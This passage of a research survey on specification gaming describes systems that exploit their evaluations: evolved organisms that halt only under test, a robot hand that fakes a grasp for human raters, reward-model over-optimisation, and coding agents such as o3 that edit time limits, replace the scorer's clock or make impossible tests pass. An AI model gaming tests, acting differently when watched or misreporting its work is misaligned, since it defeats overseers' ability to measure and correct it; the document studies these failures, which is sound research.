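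Dharna and colleagues recount a 2022 *Minecraft* experiment in which greater skill may have protected an agent from learning an exploit. OpenAI researchers first trained a network to imitate videos of people playing the game, then rewarded it for obtaining items. A glitch in the recipe menu could make an item appear in the player's inventory without any crafting. The item was useless, but the agent was still rewarded for it. The agent learned to trigger the glitch and failed to progress to better tools. Another agent, which had received extra training on the first few minutes of human games, did not learn the exploit. Its designers suggested that it was already better at making real tools, which let it earn larger rewards later.

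The inequality for the boat shows the same trade-off. Circling scores more than racing when 3T / τ is greater than n, the number of targets a boat can hit on the way to the finish. A more skilful driver may hit more targets and finish sooner, which raises n and lowers T, so racing becomes the better strategy. But greater skill can also let the boat reach a lagoon that a clumsy driver would never enter. To predict which effect will dominate, a designer has to estimate how much the agent could score both honestly and by cheating. This is harder to estimate for language-model agents that can tamper with the tests of their own code, because they have many more strategies to choose from.

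## Artificial evolution: a circuit that became a radio and organisms that played dead

The exploits in games all depended on rules or code that somebody had written, so a designer could in principle have found them by reading. In an experiment on physical equipment, an exploit can also depend on features of the laboratory that are not written down anywhere. In one such experiment, a search for an electronic oscillator produced circuits that worked as radio receivers.

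The search used artificial evolution, which copies candidates with high fitness scores more often and changes the copies at random (mutation). In this experiment, a string of numbers described each candidate, and the program also swapped sections between pairs of strings (crossover). Scores can rise greatly over thousands of generations, even though nothing in the procedure represents why a candidate does well.

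### An oscillator without capacitors

An oscillator is a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a regular rate. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve one that ran at 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge escapes. Large capacitors are difficult to make on a chip, so manufacturers usually add them as separate parts at extra cost. Layzell wanted a precise oscillator that worked without them.

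The experiment ran on the evolvable motherboard, a board Layzell designed. Its roughly 1,500 electronic switches can connect a set of components, here ten transistors, in a vast number of ways. Each candidate string specified which switches to close. A computer could set all the switches in under a millisecond, so it built and measured every candidate as a real circuit instead of simulating it.

The computer took 20 samples of the output, 100 microseconds apart, which makes a sampling window of 2 milliseconds. Write a for the average strength of the signal, f for its average frequency, and f_min and f_max for the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

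fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

The constant k converts frequency into volts, so that 25 kHz counts as 3. The formula has three parts:

- The strength a rewards any output at all, including noise.
- The expression in the last brackets is largest when the average frequency equals the target.
- The ratio f_min / f_max equals 1 for a constant frequency and falls as the frequency wanders.

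A perfectly steady 25 kHz signal therefore gets 3 points on top of its strength. If the readings varied between 20 and 30 kHz around the same average, the ratio would drop to two thirds and the signal would get only 2 points on top of its strength.

Transistors oscillate only under precise electrical conditions, which a random circuit almost never meets. Preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation confirmed this, so Layzell also rewarded output of any kind, including noise, to get evolution started. Ten of the 20 runs then produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

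### Receiving a signal instead of making one

Some circuits scored highly without oscillating properly. The researchers discovered this when they examined the output with an oscilloscope, an instrument that plots voltage over time. The signal was only 10 to 50 millivolts, compared with at least 100 for the successful oscillators, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. But the device that measured frequency responded to anything above 10 millivolts, so even this weak signal could earn points.

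Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. At 25 kHz, 2 milliseconds is only 50 cycles, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to score well.

A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the motherboard served as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with an impedance (resistance to alternating current) of at least 100 million ohms. The researchers confirmed how sensitive such inputs were. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person's hand approached, stayed high while the hand was near, and fell if the person was earthed.

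Bird and Layzell write that it "seems" the circuits were picking up radio signals. They do not report switching off the computers, which would have been the most direct test.

### The formula and the room

Anyone who read the formula could have found part of the fault. It measures the output but not its source, so an amplifier that receives a steady outside tone scores as well as an oscillator that makes one. The reward for noise also favoured amplifiers from the start. A longer sampling window, or a rule that counted frequency only above 100 millivolts, would have made the trick harder.

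The other part lay in the room, where nobody had included the computers in the description of the task or considered that the copper tracks could act as an aerial. To predict the radio, the designers would have needed to know what frequencies the computers emitted, how strongly the waves reached the bench and which arrangement of switches would pick them up. Dharna and colleagues class the case as an exploit of the environment rather than the score, but it depended on both. The amplifiers would have had no steady signal to amplify without the radio waves, and a stricter formula would have given the circuit a lower score for using them.

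The designers had guarded against one stray signal. British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz and its hum leaks into sensitive circuits, so they set the 60 Hz limit to keep hum from counting as oscillation. They had foreseen that a signal from the room could be mistaken for the circuit's own, but they blocked only the source they knew about.

They also avoided a known measurement error. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports evolved circuits that met their frequency goal through aliasing, in which an instrument that samples too rarely records a fast oscillation as a slower one. Layzell's equipment prevented this by converting the frequency into a voltage before the computer sampled it.

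Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, had already evolved a circuit directly on a chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Some parts of the chip were essential even though no wire connected them to the working circuit. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, adds that the circuit worked only within about 5°C of the temperature at which it had evolved.

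Layzell's own early experiments produced an even closer precedent. One evolved circuit was a NOT gate, which gives a high output for a low input and a low output for a high input. It had no direct connection to the 0-volt line, so it should not have worked. Its only path to 0 volts ran through the oscilloscope Layzell was using to observe it, and it stopped working when Layzell unplugged the instrument.

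So Layzell knew four years before the radio paper that evolved circuits could use equipment outside the board. The 1998 report lists this among the method's benefits, saying that evolution can exploit physical properties that conventional design cannot predict. Layzell had clearly foreseen this kind of behaviour, but not that the next example would involve radio waves.

The researchers did not regard the radio simply as a failure. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues argue that a machine can develop a new sense only if some aspects of the machine are outside its designer's control. They present the radio as the second device ever to have built its own sensor, after an electrochemical "ear" that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

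Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer has to list in advance every way the surroundings can affect the circuit. But simulators also have faults that their programmers did not anticipate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes Robert Feldt's 1997 attempt to evolve a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier. The evolved controllers braked so violently that the force exceeded the largest number the program could store. The simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero and gave the controller a perfect score for gentle braking.

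Some of the motherboard's successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. When the computer set up the same circuit again, the circuit worked with the iron on or off, but only if the switches closed in their original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuit depended on some initial condition, such as a leftover electrical charge.

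### Organisms that stopped for the test

Evolution can also run without a fitness score. In Avida, a research system whose developers include the computer scientist Charles Ofria of Michigan State University, the candidates are short programs that copy themselves. Copying errors are the mutations, and programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. Avida also gives these digital organisms numbers to process, and it runs an organism faster if it performs certain tasks with them, such as comparing two numbers.

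Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. To separate their resistance to harmful mutations from the advantage of performing tasks, Ofria tried to stop them from replicating faster. As Lehman and colleagues recount, the system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the others in the population.

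Ofria expected replication rates to stop improving. They stayed constant at first, but then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that the test always supplied the same numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the population.

The science writer Carl Zimmer gave a slightly different account earlier, in Discover (2005). He wrote that the organisms stopped processing numbers, which would have removed their extra speed but not necessarily stopped them from replicating. Either response would have beaten the test, which looked only for mutants that were faster than their parents. Both accounts come from Ofria, and neither gives measurements.

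Selection alone can produce this result. In the table below, the speeds are invented and the parent's speed is 1.

| Effect of the mutation | Speed in the test | Speed in the population | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster everywhere | 1.2 | 1.2 | Deleted |
| No effect | 1 | 1 | Survives without gaining ground |
| Faster, except on the test's numbers | 0 | 1.2 | Survives and spreads |

If the last type leaves 1.2 descendants for each one its rivals leave, its advantage after 50 generations is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100 to one. A single such mutant could take over a population of thousands. Ofria's rule made this easier by deleting every competitor whose faster replication showed up in the test.

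A single mutation that does all of this must be very rare, but the same result could come about in two steps. An organism might first acquire a fault that halts it on the test's particular numbers. Those numbers would seldom come up in the population, so the fault would do little harm and the organism's descendants could persist. The test would then miss any later mutation that made them faster. This route is a guess, since neither account traces the actual mutations.

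### Deception without intention

Playing dead is deception in the functional sense, because selection favoured it for producing a false measurement of the mutant's replication rate. An organism that stops copying itself loses time, and the only benefit of halting was surviving the test.

The evidence for this is better than in CycleGAN's case, where two pressures could have kept the code faint and nobody tested them separately. Ofria changed the cue by drawing the test's numbers from the same random distribution as the population's. Replication rates still rose, but Lehman and colleagues report that the change helped, as one would expect if the trick had depended on the fixed numbers.

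None of this requires intention, although in *Discover* Ofria imagines the organisms saying "Let's play dead". A digital organism is a short list of instructions with no representation of an experimenter or of a test's purpose. Random copying errors produced the response, and the organisms that had it survived the test.

The radio circuits do not meet the same definition. A signal near the right frequency was present at the output during those 2 milliseconds, and the computer measured it correctly. Like the tally of targets in the boat race, the score was accurate but measured the wrong thing. It would have misled only someone who took a high score as proof that the circuit was an oscillator.

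Random numbers in the test did not solve Ofria's problem, because the organisms then evolved to perform their tasks only some of the time. Suppose a task doubles an organism's replication speed and the organism performs it half the time. It has an even chance of looking slow during its one brief test, and it needs no cue that it is being tested. If it survives, it replicates 1.5 times as fast on average as an organism that never performs the task.

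The fix that worked was to track replication rates along each line of descent and remove, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This measured organisms in the environment where their replication speed mattered, so behaving differently in the test no longer helped them.

Ofria could probably have foreseen the original trick. The organisms' behaviour was supposed to depend on the numbers they received, and the test always used the same numbers. He would have found the problem by listing the differences between the test and the population, or by measuring a few organisms in both. He noticed the trick because he was also watching replication rates in the population, which the test was meant to hold constant.

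### Channels outside the task

CycleGAN, the radio circuits and the digital organisms each used a channel that the designers had not counted as part of the task. Faint differences between pixels could easily carry a photograph from one network to the other. The motherboard's copper tracks picked up a signal from the computers, and the fixed numbers in Ofria's test let the organisms tell the test from ordinary life.

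Some of these channels were easier to find in advance than others. CycleGAN's second generator receives information about a photograph only through the map, so a designer can calculate how much the map could hold. An organism in Avida receives its information through software, so a designer can compare what it gets in the test with what it gets elsewhere. On a laboratory bench, a designer cannot list every channel. Heat, wiring, a soldering iron and a measuring instrument had all affected evolved circuits before or alongside the radio waves. The designer can still block many channels by putting the board in a shielded box, or expose them by repeating the measurement in another room.

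The two evolutionary cases also show that a system can find such a channel without the gradient that led CycleGAN to its code. Random changes were enough to find the aerial and the test's numbers because partial successes could survive into the next generation.

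## Learning from human judgement: a robot hand that faked its grasp, and failures forecast by formula

When people rather than instruments measure a network's performance, the network can learn to exploit whatever they fail to see. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the method, gives this as an example of "policies that trick the evaluators".

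The researchers had developed the method partly to prevent specification gaming. They wanted people to be able to train a system without writing an objective by hand.

### How people's choices became a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe three processes that run side by side. The agent acts and learns from a predicted reward. People compare pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A separate network, now usually called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward. If r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards the network predicts for two clips, the chance that a person prefers clip 1 is taken to be

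P(clip 1 preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices. People judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model scores the rest. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant result.

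The formula shows why training did not push the hand to learn a real grasp. Suppose people prefer a clip of the hand in front of the object to a clip of the hand far away 80% of the time. The reward model then has to score the first clip higher by log 4, or about 1.4. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same on screen, people choose each half the time, so both get the same reward. A real grasp requires closing the fingers on the object without knocking it away, while a fake one only requires moving to the right place. Training is therefore likely to find the fake first, and switching to a real grasp would then not increase the reward.

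The developers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. OpenAI reports that the lines dealt with "this particular problem", but gives no figures for how often the hand faked a grasp before or after. Dharna and colleagues point out that people saw the scene from only one angle, as with the ceiling camera in the tidying robot example.

This is a clearer case of deception in the functional sense than CycleGAN's hidden code. The reward came from people's impressions, and hovering in front of the object earned a reward only because people mistook it for a grasp. Nothing suggests that the hand represented what its viewers believed.

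The post does not say whether anyone expected the trick or how the team noticed it, but the researchers could have foreseen it. A flat image carries little information about depth, and they could have tested the camera view before training by placing the hand in front of the object and asking a few people whether the hand was holding it. Dario Amodei, one of the post's authors, had also co-written the 2016 paper on reward hacking that preceded the *CoastRunners* post.

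### When the reward model guesses wrong

The same project produced another failure with a different cause. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) report in *Learning through human feedback* that agents could game the reward if people stopped giving feedback early in training. In the video game Pong, one agent learned to hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. It had reached situations that nobody had judged, and the reward model overestimated how much people would like them.

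More feedback can correct this, because a person who sees an endless rally can rate it poorly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training. But more feedback of the same kind would not have helped with the robot hand, because the reward model correctly predicted people's choices, and those choices were mistaken.

Developers later used reward models to train language models, which write answers that people or a reward model then compare. Too much of this training causes over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving and then falls. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training runs that appear to be going well even though the improvements are not real.

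*Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay on odd habits in trained language models, retells an example from Paul Christiano's time at OpenAI. The company had accidentally over-optimised a model against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. The model's stories all ended up at a wedding party, whatever the opening. The transition was usually reasonable, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The account is second-hand, the team had tested only openings from a fiction dataset, and OpenAI apparently did not investigate further.

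The essay also describes a summary-writing model that OpenAI deliberately over-optimised. It fitted almost every post into one template, with misspellings such as "postponees". The people who compared summaries presumably never preferred that spelling, but the reward model gave high scores to text unlike anything in its training data.

### Measuring the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure how quality changes as optimisation continues. Asking people would have been expensive, because each point on a curve needs many judgements, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges and called its score the "gold" score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between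 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself, using the proxy's score as the reward. The researchers recorded the gold score throughout but did not use it in the optimisation.

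They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. For each answer, compare its probability under the optimised model, π, with its probability under the starting model, π₀. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio:

D = E[log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))]

The average runs over answers from the optimised model, and all logarithms here are natural ones. If D is 6, the optimised model's answers are typically about e⁶, or 400, times likelier than they were at the start. For best-of-n sampling there is a direct formula, D = log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues used the square root of the divergence, d = √D, as their measure of distance, and found that these curves fitted the gold score R:

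Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The starting model scores zero on average. The constant α sets how much quality improves at first, β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain, and both depend on the proxy. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

### Finding the peak

True quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak comes at

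d = α / 2β, with R = α² / 4β

(One caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak comes at

d = e^(α/β − 1), with R = βd

To illustrate the curve with invented values, suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, where D = 6.25 and n is about 1,400.

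| Answers to choose from (n) | Divergence D | Distance d | True quality R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| **1,400** | **6.24** | **2.50** | **1.25** |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

For reinforcement learning with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, R peaks at about 1.5 when d = e², or about 7.4. The two distances are not comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement.

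The example also shows that a modest error in β can greatly change the predicted best number of answers. If β were really 0.25 instead of 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2, or n of about 150, almost ten times fewer answers than the 1,400 predicted. Choosing from 1,400 answers would still give a quality of 0.94, compared with a possible 1.00, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak.

Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and found that the formula still held. Most cases of gaming don't include a prediction that clearly came before the result. They also found that α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a designer could estimate the peak for a proxy of a new size.

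### Why quality falls

Simple noise explains part of the gap between the proxy and the truth. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing answers with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. The expected real improvement is

real gain = proxy gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

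where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, half of every point gained is real. But half of a growing gain still grows, so this kind of noise can never make quality fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to answers outside the range the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping. They think this accounts for most of the β term, which would explain why β shrank as proxies grew larger and became harder to exploit.

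Some findings might surprise a designer. When the researchers replaced the language model of 1.2 billion weights with one of 6 billion, the larger model gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising D during reinforcement learning, a common safeguard, did no better than stopping the training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

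They also calculated what would happen if developers retrained the proxy on fresh judgements during training. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, adding up the rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining thus adds βd log k. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four, so each extra round helps less. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from retraining. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, and it cannot hold for very large k, since it would allow unlimited improvement.

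### What the curves leave out

With such a curve, a designer can predict that quality will fall and roughly when, which counts as foreseeing the kind of failure in the terms used for earlier cases. But the designer can't tell from the curve what the bad answers will look like. Two models with the same α and β could decline in completely different ways, one by steering stories to weddings and the other by writing misspelt summaries.

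The smooth rise and fall in gold score appears only when researchers average over many questions. In one example, Gao and colleagues asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water, and let a small proxy choose from more and more answers. With 10 to choose from, it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a muddled answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55, the highest of all.

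Predicting the behaviour itself requires examining the proxy. Before training the model that wrote about weddings, for example, someone could have run the sentiment scorer on a large collection of stories and read the highest-ranked passages. Wedding scenes might well have stood out. This would have been a hint at best, because training can also produce text unlike anything in the collection, as the misspelt summaries show.

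The curves also don't account for mistakes in human judgement, because the gold model in these experiments is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation and cite the robot hand as an example. A plot of human approval during the hand's training would have kept rising as the fake improved.

They advise caution in extending the curves to more capable models. Their own models were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and the pattern may break down in models that can. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found in simulated traffic show that a smooth trend can also end in much simpler systems.

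### Tests and extensions of the curves

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the quality of their answers still follows the reinforcement learning curve, d(α − β log d). Quality here means how often the language model GPT-4 judged the answers better than human-written ones. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so these methods were evidently over-optimising more than length.

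Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model answers as random draws from a bell curve with spread σ, and prove that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most D, the improvement cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{D, log(1 + 2pM)})

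Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. The part that involves M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only those answers can be known to be better than average. The best of N random draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, a distance that grows very slowly with N. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

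The formula implies that developers should stop once D exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, because moving further from the starting model cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Doubling the data justifies increasing D by only log 2, or about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality across training sets, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. But a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for sharply diminishing returns from extra data than for the exact formula. They also used a gold model instead of people, and selected or reweighted existing answers instead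 of training a language model by reinforcement learning.

### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

Average quality is a poor guide to behaviour that occurs once in many thousands of conversations. Developers have begun to forecast the rate of such behaviour directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in use at OpenAI. Developers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove that model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The rate of misbehaviour in these replies is the forecast for the new model after release.

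For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the procedure after the model's release. They also applied the method retrospectively to earlier models. In categories that both methods could assess and where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual test on deliberately difficult prompts. Across all categories with a change that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases in 100,000 would typically correspond to a real rate of about 7 or 15.

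The forecasts did less well against a simple baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better overall, because many rates had barely changed. The simulation was more useful for larger changes, where it came closer in 8 of 11 categories.

Williams and colleagues' worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browsing tool to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. When they compared simulations that differed only in which users' conversations they started from, no forecast was off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

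Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI, an automated search of simulated conversations would have exposed it before that model's release. The company already knew about the behaviour when it ran this test, so the result is weaker evidence than a discovery made in advance. It still suggests that a trial run on realistic conversations can reveal a specific behaviour nobody has thought to test for, which a curve of average quality cannot do.

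The method still depends on a grader that recognises misbehaviour. If a reply fools the grader, neither the forecast nor the check after release will count it, so the two can agree and both be wrong. A check of the robot hand's success rate would have had the same problem if the same people had watched from the same angle.

### Extrapolating to behaviour too rare to observe

Counting cases doesn't work for very rare behaviour. OpenAI's simulation could not reliably measure anything that occurred less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one example. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also criticises the method because it loses resolution for rare and severe behaviour.

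In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt will produce the behaviour, which gives more information than recording whether it did so once. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still have a small chance of answering it. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century.

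They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, and fit a straight line. They then extend the line to make a forecast for a larger number of prompts. In this model, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.0001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 0.002. The corresponding values of −log p are 9.21 and 6.21, so the factor is 0.675. The forecast then runs as follows:

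| Number of prompts | −log p for the riskiest | Probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.21 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.19 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.83 | 5.9% |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably have found nothing, but it contains enough information to predict a prompt that succeeds about once in 17 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Even with that wide margin, a forecast can distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they give developers false confidence. Across all the tests, their method underestimated the risk 34%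 of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But they caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

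All these forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues studied only an increase in number, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model and ordinary users may find new uses for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it calculates the chance that at least one of n future prompts will exceed a chosen level of risk:

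P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the share of prompts above that level. If q is one in 10,000, the chance over 10,000 prompts is 63%. A change in how people use the model changes q, and the forecast fails with it.

Someone also has to think of a behaviour before forecasting it. The method of Jones and colleagues could estimate how often a robot hand would hover in front of an object, but only after a person had thought of hovering and found a way to detect it. The method supplies the frequency estimates that earlier cases lacked, without helping designers think of other ways a network might cheat.

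*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to change the model instead of improving the forecasting method. The designers give each task a risk score that measures how close the model comes to failure, and train the model so that a standard forecast of its highest risk scores becomes more accurate. Because a model could become predictable by failing more often, the training applies a correction only when it would lower the risk on that task. The result still depends on the risk score, which is a proxy that the designers have to choose.

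## Coding agents that tamper with their tests

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by editing files and running commands. Developers usually check its work with unit tests, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct answers. Some agents make the tests pass without making the code work, even though their designers expected this kind of failure. Similar cases had been published for years, and a few of the designers had discovered some themselves.

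### How passing tests becomes the objective

Developers first train a language model on text from the internet. They then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as mathematics and coding, as Dharna and colleagues describe. During coding training, the model works on a task until it submits a solution. A program then runs tests on the solution and typically gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

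In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares the reward r of each attempt with the average for the group:

advantage = r − average r

The update makes the steps in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard task. Seven are honest and fail, and in the eighth the model copies the expected answers into its program and passes. The average reward is 1/8, so the cheat has an advantage of 0.875 and each honest attempt has −0.125. On an easier task, six honest attempts and one cheat might pass while one honest attempt fails. The average reward is 7/8, so the cheat and each honest success have an advantage of 0.125. Training therefore favours the cheat seven times as strongly on the task the model can't yet do.

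Passing tests is only a proxy for working code, because tests cover a small share of the possible inputs. Suppose a function should report whether a number is prime, and the tests try 7, 8, 11 and 12. A program that answers yes only for 7 and 11 will pass, although it is wrong about 13. Programmers have known about this gap since at least about 1970, when the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

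The gap is wider with a coding agent because it can often read the tests and sometimes edit them. The tidying robot would have had a similar opportunity if it could have reached the ceiling camera.

### What developers already knew

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners described The AI Scientist, an agent that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. Its designers had set a time limit for each experiment. When an experiment ran too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Jeff Clune, one of the designers, had co-written the 2018 collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, so at least one member of the team knew this kind of behaviour well.

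OpenAI had a more direct warning from its own researchers. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025) described a model that learned during training to end a program early, so that the remaining tests never ran and the scoring software recorded a success. The paper's lead researcher, Bowen Baker, had also led the hide-and-seek study in which agents learned to ride on boxes.

OpenAI released its o3 model the following month. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested it on two sets of tasks and published the results that June in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In RE-Bench, agents do machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster, and can read the code that scores them. o3 cheated in about 30% of those runs. In HCAST, a larger set of software tasks where agents generally cannot see the scoring code, it cheated in 0.7%. METR thought that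 this difference in access explained most of the gap. One trick, which *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives as an example, was to replace the function that the scoring software used to tell the time.

Replacing the clock may count as deception in the functional sense, because it gives the evaluator a false measurement, while extending a time limit only loosens a rule. METR tested a finished model, so its results can't show which rewards in training produced the behavior.

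Unlike the earlier systems, a language model can also be questioned about its task. The agent that played *CoastRunners* had no representation of racing. When METR's researchers asked o3 whether its behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no in all ten trials. These answers show that o3 could recognise a cheat when asked, but they don't show that this knowledge played any part in its decision to cheat.

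### Tasks with no honest solution

Measuring how often agents cheat is difficult because someone has to read each passing solution to tell whether it is honest. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by creating tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. They took short, self-contained problems from one existing collection, LiveCodeBench, and real faults in large programs from another, SWE-bench. Then they had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written description of each task.

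One version changes a single expected answer, for example from 4 to 5. In the other, the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input. Agents were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered answer. Stronger models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

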